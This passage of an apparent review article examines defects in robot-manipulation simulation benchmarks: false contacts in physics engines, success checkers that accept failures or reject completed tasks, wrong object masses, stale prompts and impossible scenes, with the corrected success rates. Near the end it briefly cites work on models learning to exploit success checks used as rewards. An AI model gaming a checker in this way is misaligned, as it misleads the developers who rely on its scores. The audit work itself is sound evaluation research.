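According to *Physics defaultMaxDepenetrationVelocity*, the manual page for the equivalent setting in the Unity game engine, a limit set too low can stop overlapping objects from separating. The limit used here may have had a similar effect, since it applied to every contact and not just the false ones.

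### Smaller corrections on four other benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues also ran SimuGuard on RoboLab and RoboDojo, which use PhysX, and on LIBERO and RoboCasa, which use MuJoCo. The table gives success rates in percent before and after removing episodes with a simulator artefact. For RoboLab and for InternW0 on RoboDojo, the corrected figures use an estimate of how many flags were genuine, based on human review of a sample of episodes.

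| Benchmark | Policy | Episodes | Reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboLab | π0.5-DROID | 2,400 | 28.1 | 28.5 |
| RoboLab | GR00T N1.7-DROID | 2,400 | 8.8 | 9.1 |
| RoboDojo | InternW0 | 360 | 39.7 | 40.6 |
| RoboDojo | XR-1 | 40 | 40.0 | 48.5 |
| LIBERO | π0.5 | 400 | 95.2 | 95.5 |
| RoboCasa | XR-1 | 300 | 61.7 | 62.7 |

XR-1's correction on RoboDojo is the largest, but it is based on only 40 episodes of four tasks. When Zhou and colleagues tested eight models on a broader set of seven RoboDojo tasks, no model's rate changed by more than one point, and the ranking stayed the same. On RoboTwin, excluding flagged episodes from all 50 tasks raises LingBot-VA's rate from 90.8% to 93.0%, a much smaller change than on the five container tasks.

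A small correction doesn't always mean that artefacts had little effect. An artefact lowers a success rate only when it spoils an episode that the policy would otherwise have completed, and a weak policy would have completed few episodes anyway. All these corrections also exclude the affected episodes, which assumes that those episodes were as difficult as the rest. For π0.5-DROID on RoboLab, the bounds on the success rate run from 26.8% to 32.6%, so the true effect could be several times the correction of 0.4 points.

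MuJoCo produced fewer and slower ejections. SimuGuard found them in 2 of 400 LIBERO episodes and 5 of 300 RoboCasa episodes, none faster than 1.6 m/s. It also found that some LIBERO objects start inside the floor or table, but they come to rest before the policy acts.

MuJoCo also reported a badly wrong contact in one of the LIBERO episodes. As the robot put a mug into a microwave, the engine reported that the mug overlapped the microwave's plate by 242.8 mm, with a force of 412 N. MuJoCo's own distance function gave 1.4 mm. The mug shot out of the gripper and the episode failed.

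Such errors could also distort a safety score, although Zhou and colleagues measured only success. A force of 412 N is more than twice the 200 N limit that Fan and colleagues use in SafeVLA-Bench, so a policy could be recorded as committing a severe violation because the engine miscalculated a contact. In a RoboDojo episode, a false contact between a test tube and its rack delivered an impulse of 1.08 N·s at one point. This equals an average force of 270 N over one 4 ms step, which would also exceed the limit.

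The same force limit would probably miss the opening episode, the most violent ejection on the can task, because the can is so light. Accelerating a 10 g can to 22 m/s in 4 ms requires an average net force of about 55 N. A rule based on the movement of uninvolved objects would also miss this ejection, unless the can hit something on its way out.

### Objects stuck to an open gripper

RoboLab, a benchmark of 120 tasks from NVIDIA, has a contact fault that SimuGuard's ejection detector can't flag. Sometimes the robot opens its gripper and the object stays attached to a finger. In one episode, a plate stuck to a finger of the fully open gripper and rose 10 cm with it. In another, a drill hung from a finger beyond the edge of the table. The detector responds to a sudden jump in speed, and an object can stay attached without one.

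Zhou and colleagues discovered the problem while checking episodes that SimuGuard had not flagged. In one, a remote control was stuck to an open gripper. They then wrote a separate rule that flags an episode if an object is touching only the fingers half a second after the gripper opens, and then moves at least 10 cm with them within two seconds.

The rule flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes (3.7%), 109 for π0.5-DROID and 70 for GR00T N1.7-DROID. Only five of the flagged episodes succeeded. Few successes would be expected if many of these tasks require the robot to put something down, though the robot may also have been failing for other reasons.

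Dropping all the flagged episodes raises π0.5-DROID's success rate from 28.1% to 29.2% and GR00T's from 8.8% to 9.1%. These increases are probably too large, because some flags appear to be false. The researchers watched 20 flagged clips. In ten, the object stuck to the gripper or passed through it, and the other ten looked normal. If half of π0.5-DROID's flags are false, and the correctly flagged episodes succeed at the same rate as the wrongly flagged ones, its corrected rate would be closer to 28.7%. Twenty clips are too few to estimate the share of false flags precisely.

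This fault is in the simulated physics, unlike the one in RoboTwin checkers that read the gripper's commanded opening. Here the fingers are actually open, but the object moves incorrectly.

### Contacts whose cause is still unknown

Zhou and colleagues have traced only RoboTwin's false contacts to specific logic in the engine's code. They have not found what makes objects stick to the gripper or pass through it. One of the 21 bowl contacts they examined also remains unexplained, because the program they ran outside the simulator did not reproduce it.

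On RoboDojo, PhysX runs on a GPU with different contact code that doesn't use the faulty threshold, but the errors look similar. In one episode, PhysX paired a tube with the far side of a rack wall less than 5 mm thick, so it counted the gap plus the wall's thickness as an overlap of about 11 mm. In two other episodes, running the calculation on the CPU removed the false contact, as did modelling the rack as convex pieces instead of a triangle mesh. These tests narrow down where the error arises but don't identify the defect itself.

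RoboLab's ejections seem to have more than one cause. Of 832 events checked, 60 had a reported overlap at least 2 mm deeper than the objects' movement in the previous step could explain. In one, the reported overlap between a bottle and a robot finger went from zero to 30 mm in a single step, while the bottle moved 0.1 mm. Other ejections began with a real overlap, as when a spoon moved into a plate and the physics engine forced them apart.

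The smaller threshold does not fix genuine overlaps, because PhysX still tries to remove them in one step. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a heavy cube landing on a light one. The cubes overlapped by 32 mm, and the light cube left at 63 m/s, almost five times the highest speed the fall could cause. The smaller threshold made no difference. No cube in the same scene moved faster than 3.2 m/s in MuJoCo or in a simulator designed to prevent any overlap.

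## Success checkers that accept failures and reject successes

A success checker tests whether the robot followed its instruction, and it can give the wrong result even when the simulator models every contact correctly. Song and colleagues audited the checkers of RoboTwin, RoboCasa-365 and RoboDojo and found faults in 49 of 142 tasks.

### What an expert demonstration cannot test

RoboTwin skips seeds on which its scripted expert fails, so its checkers must accept at least one way of doing each task. But learned policies sometimes stop halfway, hover above a button or set an object down at an unusual angle. Because the expert never does any of these, its runs don't show how the checkers handle them.

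The way RoboTwin was built makes mismatches more likely. *RoboTwin 2.0* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a language model writes the program that drives each expert. The pipeline runs the program ten times in simulation and revises it after failures, until enough runs succeed or five revisions have failed. A language model also generates the instruction templates and the object descriptions that fill them. A policy can therefore receive an instruction that matches neither the expert's movements nor the checker's conditions.

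A phantom success is an episode that the checker counts as a success even though it does not fulfil the instruction. Song and colleagues rendered a scene from RoboTwin's Shake Bottle task in which the robot has lifted the bottle 3 cm off the table without shaking it, and the checker counts this as a success.

A silent failure occurs when the checker rejects an episode that fulfils the instruction. In Pick Dual Bottles, the rendered scene shows the robot holding one bottle in each hand, as instructed, but the checker reports failure because it also requires both bottles to be at the centre of the table.

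Both definitions apply to the moment when the benchmark gives its verdict. What the robot would have done afterwards doesn't count.

### How SimAudit searches for wrong verdicts

Song and colleagues built SimAudit, a tool that uses language models to look for states that a success checker misclassifies. Its four stages are called read, guess, stage and review. RoboTwin's Place Object Stand task, in which the robot has to put an object on a stand, illustrates how these stages work together.

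In the first stage, an agent reads the instruction templates, the checker's code and the scripted expert, if there is one. It writes down what the instruction requires separately from what the code accepts, so that the code doesn't influence its reading of the instruction. In Place Object Stand, the robot passes if the horizontal distance between the object and the stand is under 3 cm and both grippers have received a command to open. The checker doesn't test the object's height or whether the object touches the stand.

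The agent then guesses up to four states in which the checker would disagree with a person. It proposed the maximum of four for each of the 142 tasks, or 568 in total. One guess for Place Object Stand was that the robot could pass while holding the object above the stand.

To test a guess, the agent writes a short program that sets up the state in the unmodified simulator, using the robot's own motions where possible. In this case, the robot grasped a computer mouse, lifted it over the stand and received the command to open its gripper. The checker reported success on the next physics step, while the mouse was still in the gripper, 21 cm above the stand. Across the three benchmarks, the checkers gave the predicted verdict for 183 of the 568 guesses.

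Finally, a vision-language model that did not write the program reviews images from several cameras, along with the instruction and the checker's verdict but not the code. It rejects states that exist only because the program teleported an object into place, and states that a person could reasonably call a success. About two thirds of the 183 candidates failed this review. After removing duplicates, Song and colleagues had 61 defects, 40 of them phantom successes and 21 silent failures.

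Vision-language models are not very reliable at judging whether a robot succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of them on 2,197 recorded robot attempts. The best model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, was 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. No model exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks where success depends on close contact, and the models tended to report success when the images were ambiguous.

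Reviewing is easier in SimAudit because the cameras point at the relevant objects. Song and colleagues also had two annotators check the reviewer's decisions. Both independently confirmed all 61 defects, and they found no real defects in a random sample of 50 rejected candidates, so probably less than about 6% of the rejected candidates are real defects.

These checks can't show how many defects the agent never guessed, so 61 is a minimum. The audit averaged $0.78 in model fees and 18 minutes per task, or about $111 and 43 hours in total.

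### Five causes of a wrong verdict

Song and colleagues assign each defect one main cause. The table gives an example of each and the number of defects in each benchmark.

| Cause | Example | RoboTwin | RoboCasa-365 | RoboDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | A bottle passes as shaken after the robot only lifts it | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Unstated requirement | The digit 8 fails after a half turn that leaves it looking the same | 5 | 1 | 9 |
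| Proxy signal | A mouse passes as released because the gripper has received a command to open | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| Loose geometry | A straw lying across the rim of a cup passes as inside it | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Transient success | A stack of blocks passes while it is toppling | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Missing conditions, loose geometry and transient successes always produce phantom successes, where the checker accepts an incomplete task. Unstated requirements always produce silent failures, where it rejects a completed one. Proxy signals caused ten phantom successes and six silent failures. The balance differs between benchmarks. In RoboCasa-365, 17 of the 18 defects cause phantom successes, while in RoboDojo, nine of the 12 cause silent failures. RoboTwin has 20 phantom successes and 11 silent failures. Checker errors can therefore make simulated success rates too low as well as too high.

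In RoboCasa-365, many defects come from shared functions that test only contact and horizontal distance. Every task that uses one of these functions has the same defect. For example, fruit lying beside an overturned colander counts as in the colander, and an upside-down mug under the spout of a coffee machine counts as ready for coffee.

The most common problem in RoboTwin's checkers, which Zhou and colleagues had also noticed, is their reliance on the gripper command. They treat a gripper as open if the last command was above 0.8 and as closed if it was below 0.2. The command changes before the fingers move, so an episode can be counted as a success with the object still in the gripper. The strict thresholds can also reject successes. In Place Empty Cup, a robot that sets the cup on its coaster and withdraws its arm fails while the command is 0.7.

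In ten of RoboTwin's defects, the checker reports success while the robot is still holding the object. Song and colleagues continued these ten runs with the open command active, and every object ended up in the right place. A policy that goes on to release the object therefore gets credit slightly early, but the benchmark records the same success for a policy that stops there and leaves the task unfinished.

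A proxy for success can be much less accurate than a gripper command. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) used a success check that read only the robot's joint data. Of the episodes that passed this check, 238 of 500 in a cube-transfer task and 159 of 500 in a peg-insertion task were failures. Bedi disturbed the objects to cause failures, so these shares don't indicate how often such errors happen in ordinary benchmarks.

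A checker can measure everything correctly and still stop too soon. Stack Blocks Three allows each block to overhang the one below by a small amount. In the toppling stack, each pair is within this tolerance, but the overhangs add up and the stack begins to fall within 60 milliseconds, after the benchmark has already recorded a success.

### Scoring the same episodes with repaired checkers

Song and colleagues repaired the checkers by replacing the gripper command with the contact forces between the gripper and the object, matching the conditions to the instruction, and requiring the conditions to hold for one second. The repaired checkers accepted 1,233 expert episodes, which suggests that the repairs did not make them too strict for the expert's way of doing the tasks.

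The same policy episodes were then scored with the original and repaired checkers. The table gives success rates and the share of episodes whose verdict changed, in percent.

| Benchmark | Policy | Original | Repaired | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin | LingBot-VLA 2.0 | 93.9 | 90.8 | 3.3 |
| RoboTwin | LingBot-VA | 93.1 | 90.0 | 3.1 |
| RoboTwin | Evo-1 | 68.3 | 65.5 | 5.2 |
| RoboTwin | X-VLA | 64.9 | 61.6 | 4.7 |
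| RoboTwin | π0.5 | 46.2 | 42.3 | 5.6 |
| RoboCasa-365 | GR00T N1.5, all training data | 41.2 | 38.8 | 2.4 |
| RoboCasa-365 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 38.2 | 34.8 | 6.1 |
| RoboCasa-365 | GR00T N1.5, 30% of training data | 37.7 | 33.8 | 5.4 |
| RoboCasa-365 | REKI-2B | 29.8 | 28.2 | 1.5 |
| RoboDojo | Rex-M1 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 4.5 |
| RoboDojo | VPP | 30.0 | 39.1 | 9.1 |
| RoboDojo | Awomo-0.5 | 20.0 | 21.0 | 1.0 |
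| RoboDojo | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 10.9 | 11.8 | 0.9 |
| RoboDojo | StarVLA (QwenPI) | 5.5 | 9.1 | 3.6 |
| RoboDojo | StarVLA (QwenOFT) | 0.9 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

Success rates fell by about three points on RoboTwin. On RoboCasa-365, they fell by 1.5 to 3.8 points for four policies and did not change for two others, π0.5 and π0. On RoboDojo, they rose by up to 9.1 points. The ranking stayed the same on all three benchmarks.

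The RoboTwin figures cover all 50 tasks, but the RoboCasa-365 and RoboDojo figures cover only tasks in which the audit found a defect. These repairs would change the overall scores on those two benchmarks by less. The RoboDojo samples are also small, with ten starting layouts for each of 11 tasks. VPP's rise of 9.1 points is ten episodes out of 110, and its remaining gap to Rex-M1 is one episode.

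Success rates on some tasks changed far more than the averages. In RoboTwin's Click Bell, the original checker accepts a contact that the simulator registers across an air gap of up to 2 cm, so a gripper can pass by stopping above the bell. With the repaired checker, X-VLA's success rate on this task fell from 95% to 20% and π0.5's fell to zero, while LingBot-VA kept all its successes. In Move Stapler Pad, the original checker requires a precise angle that isn't in the instruction. Evo-1 had been placing the stapler on the pad a few degrees off, so it went from no successes under the original checker to success in most episodes under the repaired one.

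The number of defects of each kind poorly predicted their effect on scores. The gripper command accounts for 15 of RoboTwin's 31 defects, but grasps wrongly accepted because of it account for only 15 of the 205 changed verdicts across the five policies. Pressing without contact accounts for 92. Another 50 come from successes that did not last, although the audit had attributed only one RoboTwin defect to that cause. Auditing staged states can reveal a checker's errors, but measuring how often policies reach those states requires real episodes.

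The error rate also depends on the policy. If the repaired checkers are right, the original ones accepted about 8% of π0.5's incomplete attempts on RoboTwin and about 35% of LingBot-VLA 2.0's. This is probably because a strong policy's failures are more often near misses. So a false-acceptance rate measured on one policy can't safely be used to correct another policy's score.

Phantom successes can also make a policy look safer. A robot that stops above the bell has touched nothing, so a safety benchmark that relied on the original checker would count the episode as a safe success. Song and colleagues did not measure safety, so the size of this effect is unknown.

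### When a faster policy appears to be better

*Faster and Better?*, by Chen and colleagues, starts from the suspicious result that faster versions of a VLA scored higher than the original on some tasks. The methods used to speed it up approximate part of its computation, which shouldn't make it more capable.

The comparison covers π0.5 and three faster versions of it. Two use DP-Cache, which saves earlier outputs and reuses them. DP-Cache-Fast recomputes these outputs every fifth step and runs 2.56 times as fast as the original, while DP-Cache-Slow recomputes them every second step and runs 1.62 times as fast. The third version, ProbeFlow, shortens the calculation that generates each action and runs 1.49 times as fast.

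Nine of the 22 bugs found across seven benchmarks are mismatches between the instruction, the demonstrations and the checker. Some of the others cause the wrong instruction to load at the start of an episode. The next table gives success rates in percent before and after selected repairs. The last two tasks come from VLABench, which emphasises common sense and longer tasks, and the others come from RoboTwin.

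| Task | Repair | π0.5 | DP-Cache-Fast | DP-Cache-Slow | ProbeFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place Shoe | Accept either toe direction | 65 → 74 | 68 → 69 | 66 → 67 | 68 → 69 |
| Rotate QRCode | Remove height and release conditions | 56 → 66 | 60 → 62 | 48 → 57 | 59 → 60 |
| Handover Block | Test only the steps in the instruction | 18 → 29 | 15 → 26 | 20 → 27 | 16 → 25 |
| Place Bread Skillet | Name the arm used in the demonstrations and test for it | 42 → 35 | 47 → 32 | 39 → 29 | 46 → 32 |
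| Put Bottles Dustbin | Require the robot to bring the bottle over the bin | 24 → 24 | 26 → 22 | 28 → 22 | 28 → 22 |
| Select Drink | Require controlled removal | 35 → 31 | 17 → 12 | 20 → 17 | 19 → 9 |
| Select Mahjong | Remove the requirement to place the tile on a mat | 18 → 35 | 7 → 17 | 14 → 20 | 8 → 17 |

On all five RoboTwin tasks, at least one faster version led before the repair and π0.5 led afterwards.

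Place Shoe's checker requires the toe to point in the same direction as in the demonstrations. In one pair of episodes from the same starting state, π0.5 and DP-Cache-Fast both put the shoe on the mat as instructed, but only DP-Cache-Fast matched that direction and passed.

The Handover Block checker requires more than the instruction describes. One version of the instruction is "Grab the red block with the left arm," but to pass, the robot must also hand the block to its right arm, place it on a pad and let go.

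Put Bottles Dustbin has the opposite problem, because a bottle that the robot knocks off the table can roll into the accepted region. Chen and colleagues measured how long a bottle takes to fall into the bin, then added a rule based on that time. A bottle now counts only if the gripper that held it was directly above the accepted region at some point in the 250 milliseconds before the bottle entered. π0.5's score stayed at 24%, but all three faster versions dropped to 22%. In VLABench's Select Drink, the robot could similarly pass by dropping a juice carton, as long as the carton left the fridge.

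These reversals show that a checker can determine which version appears better, but they don't establish that π0.5 is the best. Chen and colleagues began by trying to explain unexpected leads by faster versions, so they were more likely to find faults that favoured those versions. They then extended the search to related tasks without such leads, including Select Mahjong, where π0.5 was ahead from the start.

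Small gaps could also be due to chance. The whole-number percentages suggest about 100 episodes per task. With two independent sets of 100 episodes and success rates near 65%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 13 points. Using the same starting scenes for both sets can reduce this margin, but readers need per-episode results to calculate by how much. According to *Manipulation Benchmark Audit*, most benchmarks report only an overall success rate, which isn't enough to test whether a gain is significant.

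### How a tolerance can change the leader

A checker with the right conditions still has to set a limit for each one. In RoboTwin's Scan Object, the robot has to line up a scanner with an object. The checker limits the distance between them to 70 mm and the sideways misalignment to a tolerance e.

Chen and colleagues varied e without running new episodes. For each episode, they considered the states that met all the other conditions and found the smallest tolerance at which the episode would pass, e_min. The success rate at any tolerance is then

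R(e) = (number of episodes with e_min < e) / N

With a tolerance of 25 mm, which reproduces the original scores, ProbeFlow succeeded in 36% of episodes and π0.5 in 31%. At 50 mm, ProbeFlow succeeded in 50% and π0.5 in 58%. The wider tolerance reversed the ranking because more of π0.5's attempts missed by between 25 and 50 mm.

The instruction doesn't specify how precise the alignment must be, so neither tolerance is inherently correct. A real scanner's accuracy, if known, would determine the right one. This is a design limitation because the result depends on a tolerance that the task doesn't set. Publishing the whole curve R(e) would show readers whether the choice of tolerance changes the leader.

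### Why close comparisons reverse and broad rankings do not

Suppose policy A leads policy B by g points, and a repair changes their scores by a and b points. A keeps its lead if

g + a − b > 0

A change that affects two policies' scores equally leaves the gap between them the same. On RoboTwin, Song and colleagues' repairs lowered the five policies' scores by 2.7 to 3.9 points, so the gap between any two could change by at most 1.2 points. Only the two LingBot policies, which were 0.8 points apart, were close enough for a change of that size to reverse their order, and both fell by 3.1 points.

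In the Place Shoe task, DP-Cache-Fast led π0.5 by 3 points before the repair. The repair raised DP-Cache-Fast's score by 1 point and π0.5's by 9, putting π0.5 ahead by 5 points.

Averaging over many tasks makes such reversals less likely. X-VLA lost 75 points on Click Bell, but this lowers its overall score by only 1.5 points if RoboTwin's 50 tasks have equal weight. The 8-point difference between the two corrections in Place Shoe would be 0.16 points in the overall score.

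Song and colleagues compared different policies, many separated by large gaps, while Chen and colleagues compared versions of one policy on single tasks. Developers testing whether a change has improved their own policy usually make the second kind of comparison, so a stable leaderboard offers them little reassurance.

### Whether the repaired checkers are right

The repaired checkers also depend on judgment calls, such as how long a success must last. One second is long enough to reject a toppling stack or a phone that tips over soon after the robot places it on a stand, but a one-second check would still accept an object that slides off a shelf after two seconds. The choice matters because successes that did not last account for about a quarter of the changed verdicts on RoboTwin.

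Song and colleagues also let the policy continue after the original checker has reported success. If the robot is still holding a cup at that point but releases it later, both checkers record a success, even though the original result was by definition a phantom success when it was recorded. The rescoring therefore counts only the cases in which the policy never met the repaired checker's criteria, and understates how often the original checker reported success too early.

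The extra time strengthens the result for Click Bell, because the policies that had stopped above the bell still did not press it.

The repairs also leave the physics engine unchanged, so false contacts can still throw objects out of containers and turn a good placement into a failure. A check based on contact force can also be wrong if the engine reports a false force.

Interpreting the instruction is harder than any of these problems. Song and colleagues remove every condition that the instruction doesn't mention. This works well for the digit 8, which looks the same after a half turn. It is less clearly right for Rotate QRCode, where Chen and colleagues removed the requirement to let go, because someone who asks a robot to turn an object round may well expect the robot to put it down afterwards.

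The two teams also describe RoboTwin's Adjust Bottle differently. Song and colleagues fault its checker for not testing the bottle's orientation. Chen and colleagues fault it for restricting where the bottle ends up, because they say the instruction requires only grasping and lifting. Both criticisms could be correct, because RoboTwin draws instructions from many templates but uses one checker for all of them.

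When the instruction and checker disagree, developers have to decide which one to change. For Blocks Ranking Size, Chen and colleagues kept the checker and added the missing ordering rule to the instruction. Changing the instruction requires new episodes because the policy receives different input, whereas developers can apply a revised checker to existing recordings.

Checker errors matter even more if developers use the same code for training. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to judge robot behaviour, describes systems that use a simulator's success check to select training examples or as the only reward. A policy trained with the original Click Bell checker would receive full reward for stopping above the bell. Wan and colleagues note that researchers have shown models learning to exploit such checks in language-based reasoning tasks, but have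 not yet shown this in robot policies. The survey also finds that papers report a checker's error rate far less often than the success rate it produces.

Replacing hand-written checkers with a vision-language model would currently make real differences between policies harder to detect. At the best balanced accuracy Navasardyan and colleagues measured, 0.77, the model's acceptance rate is 54 percentage points higher for successes than for failures (2 × 0.77 − 1 = 0.54). If that held for both policies in a comparison, a real gap of 10 points would appear as 5.4. The original checkers accepted about 98% of π0.5's completed attempts on RoboTwin and 8% of its incomplete ones. With those error rates, the same gap would appear as 9 points.

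## Object masses, starting states and random seeds

Even when a checker judges an episode correctly, the score can mislead if the simulator set up the wrong task. Objects may weigh a fraction of what they should or start in midair, and two policies given the same seed may face different scenes.

Chen and colleagues found faults of this kind in the same audit that examined why faster approximations of π0.5 outscored the original. The papers introducing the two speed-up methods, DP-Cache and ProbeFlow, had also reported gains on some benchmarks. The researchers ran all four versions from the same trained weights, so any difference in score must come from the approximation, the benchmark or chance.

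Fewer than half of the 22 bugs they found involve the success checker's rules.

| Kind of bug | Number | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, demonstrations and checker disagree | 9 | RoboTwin, VLABench |
| Wrong or polluted prompt | 3 | LIBERO-PRO, LIBERO-Plus |
| Invalid starting scene | 3 | LIBERO-PRO, RoboCasa, RoboDojo |
| Incomplete seeding or unspecified software version | 4 | RoboTwin, VLABench, LIBERO-Plus, LIBERO |
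| Scene depends on earlier episodes | 2 | RoboTwin, RoboCasa |
| Incomplete restoration of a saved state | 1 | RoboCasa |

They also list four design limitations: checkers that ignore how an object reached its target, fixed tolerances that can decide the ranking, simulated controllers that smooth out jerky motion, and unrealistic object masses.

### A hammer that weighs one gram

RoboTwin's code gives a default mass of 10 g to more than 60% of the movable objects in the audit. The hammer in Beat Block Hammer is set separately to 1 g, while a real one weighs about 600 g. LIBERO and RoboCasa calculate most masses from the volume of the collision shape, using a density of 100 kg/m³, a tenth that of water. This gives one LIBERO plate a mass of 11.5 g instead of 150 g.

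An object's mass affects which grasps hold. To lift an object, the gripper's friction has to support its weight, which is 0.1 N for a 10 g fan and 5.9 N for a 600 g one. If the gripper holds the fan 5 cm from its centre of mass, it must also resist a twisting torque of 0.005 N·m at 10 g and 0.29 N·m at 600 g. Chen and colleagues show a grasp near the fan's edge that succeeds at 10 g but lets the fan slip and fall at 600 g.

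The table gives success rates in percent before and after the object masses were corrected. The last three tasks are from LIBERO and the others are from RoboTwin.

| Task | Mass (g) | π0.5 | DP-Cache-Fast | DP-Cache-Slow | ProbeFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat Block Hammer | Hammer, 1 → 600 | 79 → 27 | 87 → 19 | 82 → 19 | 86 → 22 |
| Place Fan | Fan, 10 → 600 | 40 → 38 | 61 → 33 | 51 → 38 | 59 → 34 |
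| Place A2B Right | Bell, 50 → 150 | 71 → 68 | 74 → 59 | 78 → 62 | 68 → 62 |
| Stack Blocks Three | Block, 10 → 50 | 26 → 34 | 26 → 31 | 18 → 26 | 28 → 31 |
| Mug Placement in Microwave | Mug, 31 → 300 | 94 → 60 | 98 → 56 | 94 → 52 | 98 → 50 |
| Two-Mug Placement | Mug, 16 → 250 | 98 → 88 | 94 → 82 | 94 → 82 | 94 → 80 |
| Plate Pushing | Plate, 11.5 → 150 | 100 → 86 | 100 → 90 | 100 → 80 | 100 → 88 |

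Before the correction, a faster version led on five of the seven tasks. Afterwards, π0.5 led or tied for the lead on six. The exception was Plate Pushing, where all four had perfect scores with the light plate and DP-Cache-Fast scored highest with the heavy one.

The largest reversal was on Place Fan, where π0.5 went from 21 percentage points behind DP-Cache-Fast to 5 points ahead. If these figures also come from about 100 episodes each, the margin of error is again roughly 13 points, so chance could explain π0.5's 5-point lead but not its earlier 21-point deficit.

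Heavier objects can make a task easier. All four versions stacked blocks more successfully at 50 g than at 10 g, perhaps because a careless touch moves a heavy block less. Zhou and colleagues saw a larger effect on RoboTwin's Place Can Basket, where LingBot-VA's success rate rose from 74.4% to 95.6% when they ran new episodes with a 100 g can instead of a 10 g one. An overlap throws the heavier can out about as often as the lighter one, but more slowly and less far, which may explain part of the rise.

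A change in mass does not affect all methods equally, even when none is an approximation of another. *PiHand* (2026), which trains simulated hands to manipulate objects, compares its own method with two simpler ones. At the normal mass, the simpler methods succeeded in 62.8% and 58.5% of attempts. When the mass doubled, the first fell to 40.3% and the second to 48.2%, reversing their ranking. The paper's own method fell only from 72.4% to 71.4%.

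### Retraining with the correct mass

π0.5 learned these RoboTwin tasks from demonstrations with the wrong masses. Its lower scores may therefore reflect unfamiliar objects as well as harder tasks. A policy that has only ever lifted a 10 g fan has had no reason to learn a firm, central grasp.

Chen and colleagues tested whether DP-Cache-Fast had lost its lead over π0.5 on Place Fan because the policy had not been trained with the heavy 600 g fan. They collected 100 successful scripted demonstrations with that fan and trained the existing policy on them for 3,000 further steps. With the heavy fan, π0.5's success rate rose from 38% to 53%, and DP-Cache-Fast's rose from 33% to 45%. DP-Cache-Fast still trailed π0.5, so the lack of training with the heavy fan doesn't explain the lost lead.

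The retrained π0.5 also did better with the heavy fan than the original did with the light one (53% against 40%). Some of this gain probably comes from extra practice at a single task. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give another copy of π0.5 the same amount of extra training with a 10 g fan.

The retraining result covers only Place Fan. On Beat Block Hammer, π0.5's fall from 79% to 27% could be mostly due to unfamiliarity with the heavier hammer. That fall shows that a policy trained with a 1 g hammer can't be relied on to use a 600 g one, but it doesn't show how well π0.5 could learn to use the heavier one.

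### How a wrong mass could affect safety scores

Chen and colleagues measured success, not safety, but simple mechanics suggests that a wrong mass would bias the results of different safety rules in opposite directions. If the coefficient of friction between the LIBERO plate and the table is 0.5, a sideways push of about 0.06 N would slide the plate at 11.5 g, but at 150 g it would take 0.74 N. A rule based on movement would therefore flag gentle contacts that would not move a real plate.

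A force rule would instead undercount violations, because the force of an impact grows with the object's mass. If the plate drops onto the table, the simulated force is 13 times too low. Correcting the mass could raise the violation rate under the force rule and lower it under the other rule, without any change in the robot's motion.

### Prompts left over from another task

LIBERO-PRO modifies LIBERO's tasks to test whether policies have memorised them. Its Task variants keep the scene the same but change the goal. The task's definition file contains the new goal, but the benchmark's loader builds the prompt from the file's name, which still describes the old one. For example, a policy is told to "turn on the stove" when the checker requires the stove to be off, so it will fail if it follows the prompt perfectly.

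Chen and colleagues changed the loader to read the prompt from the definition file. π0.5's success rate then rose from 0.4% to 53.2% on the Spatial-Task set, from 8.6% to 20.0% on Goal-Task, and from 0% to 10.6% on Object-Task. π0.5 does have trouble with changed goals, since it still failed at least 80% of episodes in Goal-Task and Object-Task. But its original Spatial-Task score was low largely because of the loader, and not because π0.5 repeats memorised tasks whatever the instruction, as the original scores had suggested.

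The paper reports that the repair moved π0.5 from last to first on Spatial-Task, but this matters much less than the rise in scores. Before the repair, all four versions scored 0.4% or 0.6%, and afterwards they scored between 52.2% and 53.2%. The scores are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests that each version was run for 500 episodes and that the ranking depends on only a handful of them.

Later papers may still be using scores that the fault lowered. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports that its own model succeeds on 57.4% of the Task variants. It compares this with 0.75% for π0.5, a figure from LIBERO-PRO's original results that is close to the scores before the repair. A model that followed the old prompts could hardly reach 57.4%, so the new model probably received correct prompts.

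After the repair, π0.5 averaged 27.9% across the three sets above. Using that figure instead of 0.75% would raise π0.5's average over the four types of change in the newer paper from 53.3% to about 60%. The new model averaged 62.1%, so its lead would shrink from almost nine points to about two. This estimate is rough because it leaves out LIBERO's suite of longer tasks, and the two papers may have used differently trained copies of π0.5.

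LIBERO-Plus, another modified version of LIBERO, has a milder problem. Its loader also takes prompts from file names, so some prompts end with camera settings or the number of the starting state. On one set of tasks with altered camera views, π0.5 scored 84.3% with these prompts and ProbeFlow scored 90.2%. With clean prompts, both scored about 92%, so ProbeFlow's lead of almost six points disappeared.

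### Scenes that are impossible or already complete

LIBERO-PRO can replace a living-room table with a kitchen, but it saves the new starting positions in one folder and loads positions from another, so objects in the kitchen start at their living-room positions. They appear in midair, fall and bounce off the table, and the robot can't complete the task even with a correct prompt.

In RoboDojo's Organize Table, the robot has to put the remaining objects in a drawer, but the scene contains no such objects. In RoboCasa's Arrange Drinkware, the robot has to move items from one counter to another, but the software sometimes selects the same counter as the start and the destination, so the task is complete before the robot moves. When Chen and colleagues replaced the scenes that started in a successful state, π0.5's success rate fell from 20% to 0%. A motionless robot could also have succeeded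 in those scenes, and its successes would have counted as safe.

Small faults can matter when scores are close to 100%. *Mixture of Horizons in Action Chunking* (2025) describes a collision bug in LIBERO's Spatial suite that can make a bowl stick to a ramekin, which makes the task impossible. In other episodes, the simulator failed to register a completed task. Without these two faults, the paper's version of π0.5 would have scored 99.8% instead of 98.8%. One point is a large difference on LIBERO. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) cites a comparison of three models whose average scores were within 1.36 points of each other.

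To avoid impossible scenes, Hickok's own benchmark for a low-cost robot arm checks that each layout leaves enough room between objects for a successful placement before using it. Hickok also controlled the arm remotely to confirm that it can grasp every object.

### LIBERO objects that start inside the floor

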